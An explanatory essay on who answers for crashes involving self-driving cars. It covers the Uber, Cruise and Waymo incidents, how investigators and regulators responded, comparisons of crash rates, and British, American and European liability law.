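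Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 to 45 mph, and the system's pedestrian detection had a limit of 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In this respect, an ordinary safety feature that doesn't count as driving automation could do more than the level 4 prototype that had replaced it.

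Uber later fixed most of these faults. Its revised software kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and braked in an emergency without the delay. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's system could stay on. When Uber ran the revised software on data from the crash, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

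### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that operators used to record events. The tablet's data showed no such activity. Her phone had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., before the car left Uber's premises. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

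Herzberg appears in the dashcam footage only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests. In a test four days later, a police officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was looking for a pedestrian and had plenty of time, so the distance is longer than could be expected of an ordinary driver. The NTSB's more cautious estimate, which allows for the bend that the car was leaving when its radar first detected Herzberg, gives an attentive driver two to four seconds to notice her and start braking.

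### The Board's findings on Uber and Arizona

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly suggested impairment. The Board does not assign blame when it names a probable cause, and federal law bars the use of its crash reports in lawsuits for damages.

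Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that work. Each test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, usually after somebody had reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos.

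Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to a single operator. It told investigators that the tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators. Having a colleague in the next seat also made it harder for an operator to watch television at work.

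Under an Arizona executive order of March 2018, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the cars met certain basic requirements. Uber's car had an operator on board, so the company didn't need to file a statement and never did. The state therefore relied on the operator for safety without asking how Uber chose, trained or watched its operators. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the Board reported in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

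The Board recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test, include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have their applications reviewed by experts before testing began. It also asked NHTSA to make developers' safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them. The reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued testing permits to 62 companies.

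### Who answered

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no jury had to divide the fault among Uber, the operator and Herzberg, as a jury later did between Tesla and McGee in the Key Largo case.

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. The decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety management. Polk also referred Vasquez's case back to the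 Tempe police for more investigation, according to Shepardson and Somerville (2019), in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The original charge carried at least a year in prison. Under the plea agreement, the court would reclassify her offence as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15.

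### A task that people do badly

The case for blaming Vasquez is strong. Her main duty was to watch the road, and she knew that Uber banned phones. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians. She started the show before the drive, so her inattention was not a momentary lapse by somebody struggling to stay alert. If she had been watching, she would probably have had time to stop.

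The case against blaming Vasquez is that Uber had given her a job at which people reliably fail. The NTSB describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and cites research showing that they get worse at it as the automation improves. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that such routine runs made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and finds it inexplicable that the Board recognised this and still named her as the probable cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind.

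Green's argument is more persuasive about wandering attention than about the phone. An operator who stares at an empty road for an hour and reacts too late has failed at something people can't do reliably, but leaving a phone in a bag is easy. Many uneventful drives may explain why Vasquez thought the show was safe to watch, but watching it was still her choice, and some blame for it is fair.

Her fault does little to reduce Uber's, though. The company had already caught 18 operators with phones despite checking very little, so it had good reason to expect another. Replacing Vasquez with a more careful colleague would have made only her car safer during that shift. A second operator or a camera that sounded an alarm when the operator looked away would have protected people from inattentive operators across the fleet, and Uber adopted both after Herzberg's death. Yet only Vasquez, who had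 the least control over how Uber ran its tests, was convicted, a pattern that some writers call a "moral crumple zone".

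## Driverless taxis: Cruise in San Francisco and Waymo near schools

Uber's test car had Vasquez in it to catch the software's mistakes, but by 2023 Cruise and Waymo were running cars in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016, and the company had been charging for driverless rides since June 2022. Waymo was formerly Google's self-driving car project. Both companies operated at level 4, but their staff could still provide remote assistance, which means giving a car information or advice from a distance without steering it.

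### The collision at Fifth and Market

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When it turned green, both set off. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof. It then threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

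The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later filed with a state regulator. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and documents, and Cruise blacked out many technical details before publication.

The car's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either of them would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other or where she might end up if they did. She landed 21.5 feet in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software sent the command to brake about half a second after she landed, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.

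Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had started braking by the moment she landed, which left no time to react to her landing. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier. People typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer that recognised the first collision as a danger could have started braking in time. Exponent wrote in its summary that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had recognised that danger, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

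Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to an earlier fault. While the woman was crossing the car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### Why the car moved again

The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second after running the woman over. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with her underneath.

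Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to what they had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. Identifying what had been hit caused no problem here, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. It determined the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. The car's own body then hid most of the woman from its lidars, which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact.

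After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place. After a side impact, it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software misidentified as a mechanical fault. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

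Pulling over is a sensible default, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. But waiting needlessly would have done far less harm than driving on when the car should have waited, since it would have blocked a lane for perhaps a minute. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

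Cruise also had people who could have stopped the car. Contractors at its remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes, one of them saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. The software had not sent them a request for help. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move after hitting someone. Cruise had remote staff for situations the software could not handle, but it relied on the software to detect those situations, and the software treated this collision as one it could handle.

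### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had disclosed, and Cruise included the firm's report in the same filing. At 3:45 a.m. on the night of the crash, an engineering director told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day.

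The staff who gave the briefings did not mention the dragging. They planned to rely on a 45-second video to show it, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Senior managers were preoccupied with press reports that blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a shorter video that stopped before the dragging, and did not correct the public account once they knew more.

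The written reports caused Cruise more legal trouble. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including what happened after the impact. Cruise's first report and another filed ten days after the crash both left out the dragging, although Cruise had sent the agency the full video on the first day.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. It accused the company of withholding information about the car's second movement. Newsday reported that state regulators also acted because they considered the cars a danger to the public. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software.

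The federal penalties concerned only Cruise's reporting. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for several incomplete crash reports, two of which omitted the dragging. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving the agency a false record. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and run a safety compliance programme (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. California's utilities commission opened its own case over incomplete information and misleading public statements.

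Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead the regulators. Ten months later, the company admitted a charge that includes the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The law firm's finding calls for some caution because it was working for Cruise and interviewed no regulators. But a company can have business reasons to admit a charge it might have beaten at trial, and sending the full video on the first day is some evidence against an intent to hide it.

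The $2 million in federal penalties was for Cruise's incomplete reports, not for how its car drove. The police cited the Nissan's driver and the injured woman for traffic violations. Prosecutors could find the omissions by comparing a form with a video, but to punish the driving they would have needed a standard for how well software must interpret a collision. Penalties for incomplete reports still protect the public, because a regulator cannot order a recall for a fault it does not know about.

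The consequences also reached more senior people at Cruise than at Uber, where only the operator was convicted. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive and co-founder, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also laid off 24% of its staff, most of whom cannot have been involved in the crash or the briefings, and its robotaxi service no longer exists.

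### Stopped school buses in Austin

Waymo's best-documented fault was driving past stopped school buses, though no collision was involved. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, since children may be about to cross the road. From the start of the 2025/26 school year, the Austin school district reported several incidents involving Waymo cars. NHTSA began to investigate in October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

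The violations continued, and NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m. a bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another incident two days later involved a bus on a route for pupils with special needs.

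On 12 January the Waymo car did better than most of the human drivers around it. Five of them also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved off. Without the agent's answer, the car might have stayed where it was. This was the opposite of automation bias, because the software's tentative assessment was correct and a person's answer overrode it.

The NTSB had not established why the agent answered "No". The question may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" could refer to either. The decision also depended entirely on one reply. Using the earlier threshold rule, suppose that passing a loading bus is 999 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then wait whenever the chance that the signals are on exceeds 0.1%. If its own cameras put that chance at 50% and agents are wrong once in 100 answers,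 a "No" lowers it to 1%, which is still ten times the threshold. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a very reliable agent may not be reliable enough to decide alone that a car can pass a school bus. Getting a second opinion or requiring the car to wait until the stop arms fold would delay it by a few seconds.

The agent gave a false answer to a simple question, but blaming only the agent would overlook that Waymo chose the wording, what the agent could see and how much weight the answer carried, just as Uber had chosen how Vasquez worked. Another question is who gets the ticket for an offence that Texas law defines as a driver's failure to stop.

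### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was heading north at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The car braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

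The car behaved much better after the impact than Cruise's had. It stopped in its lane and stayed there while a remote agent called the emergency services. It moved to the kerb only later, on the agent's directions, and waited there for the police.

Waymo says that the car had slowed to about 6 mph when it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the starting speed but gives no speed at impact. Waymo's claim can be tested with the formula for a car that brakes at a steady rate:

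v² = u² − 2ad

Here u is the speed when braking starts, v the speed at impact, a the rate of braking and d the distance over which the car brakes. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the squared speed by 17² − 6² = 253, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph reduces it by 17² − 14² = 93. If both braked equally hard, the imagined human would therefore have braked over 93 / 253, or 37%, of the distance the car did. At a firm 7 m/s², that is 1.3 metres for the human and 3.6 metres for the car. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds.

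Waymo's claim thus implies that its car began to brake about three-tenths of a second before an attentive person would have. That is believable, since research cited in Exponent's report on the Cruise crash found that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Braking earlier would also matter, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 14 mph has over five times as much as one at 6 mph.

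The comparison assumes, though, that the human would also have been doing 17 mph. By the same formula, the car could have stopped within the distance it braked over from any speed up to 15.9 mph, the square root of 253. The limit was 25 mph where the crash happened, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before. If the car had kept to 15 mph a little longer, with the same reactions and brakes, it would have stopped before it reached her. A person driving at 10 mph would also have stopped in time, even braking 0.3 seconds later than the car did. These results assume that Waymo's own figure for the impact speed is right and that the braking was steady, but a small error in either assumption would not change them much.

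A careful driver might well have gone more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the crash, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue instead. In either version the driver's view was blocked, outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in those conditions. Waymo's figure of 14 mph doesn't answer that, because it covers only how fast a driver reacts once the child has appeared, not how a driver should approach a place where a child might run out.

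### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo has a much stronger case for its fleet as a whole. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's own researchers wrote it. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the rates with human drivers' rates, derived from police reports and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results.

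*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, though it is a preprint. Waymo also publishes running totals, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Peer-reviewed, by company staff | Independent preprint | Company data |
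| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes a person would report to police | | 68% fewer | |
| Crashes with any injury | | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury | 85% fewer | | 95% fewer |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 92% fewer | One crash, too few to judge | 93% fewer with injury |

The hardest part of any such comparison is counting the same things on both sides. Waymo must report very minor contacts, while more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving level 4 cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. These judgements are subjective, but Teoh and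 colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

The size of the advantage depends on the city and on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and no advantage in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. Much of that reduction comes from Waymo's estimate that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported injuries and weights it towards the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and covered the whole urban area. Both approaches are defensible. Measured against the lower figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about half the human rate, but not 90% below it.

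The independent data are too limited to show much about deaths or pedestrian crashes. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. Waymo's cars had none over that distance, but if they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a one in three chance of that result. Their single pedestrian crash is compatible with a rate anywhere from 97% lower to 69% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later totals are more informative because they cover five times the distance. They include about three serious or fatal crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the company's benchmark, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked these totals yet.

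Some of the difference has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The comparisons also leave out motorways. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is fair for judging whether the fleet makes the roads safer, but in Santa Monica Waymo compared its car with an attentive driver instead.

The results can't be extended to other companies either, since only Waymo publishes its mileage. Cruise had 41 crashes of comparable severity before it stopped, but nobody can calculate its crash rate without the mileage. Federal crash data also don't distinguish between staff who steer a car remotely and staff who only advise it, so they help little in judging remote assistance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) praises the cars and calls for a better federal monitoring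 system.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), from an outlet that campaigns for public transport, points out that they exclude cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. The 12 January incident doesn't count towards Waymo's crash rate because no child stepped out. Streetsblog adds that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's do. A lower crash rate per mile helps the public less if the service puts more miles on the road.

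### One injury and the average

Waymo's totals imply roughly 180 crashes with a reported injury in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 1,020 expected under its benchmark. A regulator deciding whether to allow the fleet should care a great deal about that difference of about 840 crashes. Someone hurt in one of the 180 will want to know whether the crash came from something the company should have done differently, and who pays. In most cases, Waymo probably won't have to pay. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes they counted, and possibly in another five.

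Nobody can identify those few from the average. A bus driver who runs a red light and injures someone has to answer for it even after thirty years of safe driving, and nobody would let her offset the injury against the crashes a worse driver would have had. Her record might affect how harshly a court treats her, but not whether she ran the light. The equivalent question in Santa Monica is whether 17 mph was too fast at that spot, and 271 million miles driven elsewhere have almost no bearing on it.

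The analogy is also too favorable to the company in one respect. When a human driver misjudges a school bus, the mistake is that driver's own, but Waymo's 3,067 cars ran the same generation of software and could all make the same mistake. A fleet can therefore have an excellent average safety record and still repeat one dangerous error, which an investigator is more likely to find by studying a single incident than by looking at the total.

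Requiring Waymo to pay ordinary compensation for the injuries its cars cause does not slow down a technology that saves people from injury. If a company's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, it also pays less per mile, which gives it an advantage over more dangerous competitors. Liability would be a serious worry if Waymo had to pay for every crash near one of its cars, or if juries punished it more harshly than they would a person.

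## Laws that name who answers for a self-driving car

After the crashes in Key Largo, Tempe and San Francisco, courts, prosecutors and regulators had to work out who should answer, mostly under laws that assumed a human driver. Britain has tried to settle this in advance with two statutes. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires an insurer to compensate the victim. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for keeping the car safe, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives. The first has been in force since April 2021, but most of the second will not take effect until regulations are made. A taxi service that opened in London in September 2026 may fall outside the main protections of both.

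### The insurer pays first

Motor insurance traditionally covers harm caused by a driver's fault. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *The road ahead* that a crash is more likely to come from a fault in the vehicle when the car drives itself. If the driver did nothing wrong, the insurer would owe nothing, and the victim would have to sue the manufacturer over the car's software.

Section 2 of the 2018 Act makes the insurer liable if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect, only that the car at least partly caused the accident. The insurer must pay for death, injury and most property damage, but not for damage to the car itself. The person in the driving seat can also claim for their own injuries. Some public bodies don't have to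 insure their vehicles, in which case the owner pays.

Under the Act, an "automated vehicle" is one on the Secretary of State's published list of vehicles that can drive themselves safely. It is "driving itself" only in a mode where no person controls it or needs to monitor it.

The insurer has few ways to reduce what it owes. If the victim was partly to blame, her compensation falls as it would in any other accident claim. An owner who makes forbidden changes to the software, or fails to install an update that he should know is critical to safety, may lose cover for his own injuries. The insurer must still pay a stranger he injures, but can then recover the money from him if the policy allows it. The insurer also owes nothing to a person in charge who was wholly to blame for the accident because he carelessly let the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate, for example by switching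 on a motorway system in a village street.

Under section 5, the insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault, which could be the manufacturer, a software developer or another driver. Once a judgment, an arbitration or an agreement has fixed the amount owed to the victim, anyone else who was liable to her becomes liable to the insurer instead. If the insurer recovers more than it paid out, it must give the victim the difference.

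### A company to answer for the driving

The 2024 Act uses a system of authorisation to deal with two questions that compensation doesn't settle: who must correct a dangerous fault, and who has broken the law when a driverless car runs a red light. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road in order to intervene immediately. The government assesses this for particular places and conditions, so a car could qualify for motorways but not for towns. The government must also adopt a statement of safety principles, which aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the human average used in most comparisons with Waymo's cars.

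Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The entity must be of good repute and financial standing, and the government must record its identity in a public register. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the government will also be able to order redress for road users who suffer loss or "inconvenience" because a company broke the rules.

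The entity has general responsibility for the car's continued safety, but it does not automatically owe damages for every crash. The victim claims from the insurer, which can recover the money from the entity only if the entity was itself legally liable for the harm.

For journeys with nobody ready to take over, the Act allows the government to license operators who are responsible for detecting and responding to problems. This would cover failures like the remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Regulations can also require a company to name an individual responsible for the information it gives the government, which might have prevented incomplete crash reports like Cruise's.

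### Protection for the person in the driving seat

Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving. Under section 47 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the user commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven while the system is engaged, such as speeding or jumping a red light. The user can still commit offences that concern their own condition, such as being drunk, and remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car parked illegally. They also lose the protection if they tamper with the car to make the system work where the government has not authorised it.

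A car may issue what the Act calls a transition demand, which requires the user-in-charge to take over. The car must give the user enough time to prepare, continue to drive safely in the meantime, and deal safely with a failure to respond. The user's immunity ends when that period runs out, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. Autopilot gave George McGee less than two seconds' warning before the Key Largo crash, but he would not have qualified as a user-in-charge even with more warning, because Autopilot was only a level 2 system.

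The 2024 Act also addresses the complaint that names such as "Autopilot" make drivers too trusting. A government consultation document on the UK Parliament website describes two offences. One is using certain marketing terms for vehicles that are not authorised, and the other is any commercial communication likely to confuse users into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. Prosecutors would not have to show that the confusion caused a crash, which was the difficult step for the plaintiffs suing Tesla over its marketing.

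### What is in force

The Act's authorisation system is not yet in operation. The government published a draft of the safety principles only in June 2026, and it cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a final version. The law firm Anthony Gold Solicitors, in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), expects the full regulations in late 2027. Until the government authorises a vehicle, nobody can be a user-in-charge, so the immunity does not yet apply to anyone.

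| Part of the law | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since 21 April 2021, for listed vehicles |
| Permits for driverless passenger services (2024 Act) | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Authorised self-driving entities and licensed operators (2024 Act) | Awaiting regulations |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge (2024 Act) | Depends on authorisation |

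The permits allow companies to carry passengers without a driver before the rest of the Act takes effect. The government grants them, but in London it first needs the consent of the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL). In October 2026 TfL had still not published its guidance on when it would consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends giving TfL the licensing power, as it already has for taxis.

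On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars driven by Wayve's software, with authorisation for 15 vehicles. TfL licensed the cars by an older route, as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. During a demonstration two days before the launch, the driver briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*.

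### The same collision with and without a safety driver

Suppose a self-driving taxi turns at a London junction and hits a pedestrian who stepped into the road while looking at her phone. A software fault made the car misjudge her speed. Her injuries and lost earnings come to £200,000, and a court would find her 20% to blame.

In the first version, the car is on the government's list and doesn't need anyone to monitor it. The pedestrian has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself, but doesn't need to find out why. The insurer owes her:

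£200,000 × (1 − 0.20) = £160,000

It can then try to recover this from the developer. If it can prove that the developer was legally liable to her for the full amount, it gets all £160,000 back. If it can't, it bears the loss, and she keeps her compensation.

In the second version, the car makes the same mistake with a safety driver supervising, as in the Uber and Wayve service. British trials of this kind require a driver who is "ready, able and willing to resume control", according to the government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). A car that needs such a driver needs monitoring, so it doesn't seem to be "driving itself" under the 2018 Act. Anthony Gold Solicitors reach the same view with some doubt, because the legal test depends on the car's operating mode and the driver's duties, not just on whether someone is in the seat. Separately, section 2 does not apply to a car that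 is not on the list, whoever is supervising it.

The pedestrian must then rely on ordinary claims. If the car began its turn slowly and the safety driver had three seconds to brake but was looking elsewhere, she can probably show that he was negligent, and the insurance covering his driving should pay the same £160,000. But if the car lurched towards her half a second before the impact, even an attentive driver would not have had time to react. She would have to use sensor recordings and software logs that the companies hold to prove that the developer was negligent or the car was defective, and she might receive nothing if she failed.

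| | Car driving itself, on the list | Safety driver supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays her first | The insurer | Whoever she can prove liable |
| What she must prove | That the car at least partly caused the accident | The driver's negligence, or a defect or negligence behind the software |
| If nobody can explain the software's mistake | She still receives £160,000 | She may receive nothing if the driver was careful |
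| The person in the driving seat | Immune from prosecution for the driving, once the 2024 Act applies | Open to prosecution as a driver |

So a safeguard meant to protect the pedestrian can make it harder for her to get compensation. But in many crashes the supervisor will have had time to act, and an ordinary negligence claim will work. The problem arises when the software's error is too sudden for him to correct, and it would then be unfair to blame him.

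The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will only partly close this gap. Its Schedule 2 will abolish the list and redefine "driving itself" as travelling with an authorised automation feature engaged. If a company then kept an employee in an authorised taxi as an extra precaution, the pedestrian could still claim from the insurer. A trial car that the government had not yet authorised would remain outside section 2. Under the wording of the present law, even a taxi with no safety driver that runs on a permit is covered only if it is also on the list.

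### The American patchwork

The United States has no federal statute on who pays when a self-driving car crashes. NHTSA leaves liability to the states and their courts. According to a legal advisory in The National Law Review, injured people therefore sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, and at level 4 they may have claims against the carmaker, the developer of the driving system or the remote operator. Level 3 cars raise harder disputes, because the system may issue a takeover request too late or the driver may fail to respond. Some carmakers have retreated from level 3 because of this risk.

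Without a human driver, the police also have nobody to ticket. California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, partly addresses this. Officers can send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator when a car breaks a traffic law with its driving system engaged, for example by passing a stopped school bus. The state considers these notices when deciding whether a company may keep its permit. Companies must also provide an emergency hotline and be able to move their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official request.

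These notices are most useful for faults like the one Waymo's cars showed in Austin, because repeated notices for the same manoeuvre would suggest a problem in the software. They don't compensate people who have been hurt, who still have to sue.

The main federal proposal would not change that. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which the Republican congressman Robert Latta introduced in February, would require manufacturers to submit detailed evidence that their cars are safe. It would also override conflicting state bans on making such vehicles. The bill contains no new rules on liability, and a manufacturer that complied with it could still face lawsuits under state law. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11, on party lines. In spring 2026 it was still before the full Energy and Commerce Committee, where The National Law Review expected further changes.

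Leaving liability to the courts lets judges adapt familiar rules to facts that no legislature foresaw, and lets a jury divide the fault among several parties, as the Key Largo jury did between Tesla and McGee. But Tesla was still contesting the verdict more than seven years after that crash. A person with hospital bills can't easily wait that long, and a company that knows this can offer a low settlement.

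### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union has concentrated on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product in its own right. The developer of a defective driving program can therefore be liable even if it took all reasonable care. A manufacturer can also be liable if its update introduces a defect, or if it fails to supply an update that the car needs to stay safe.

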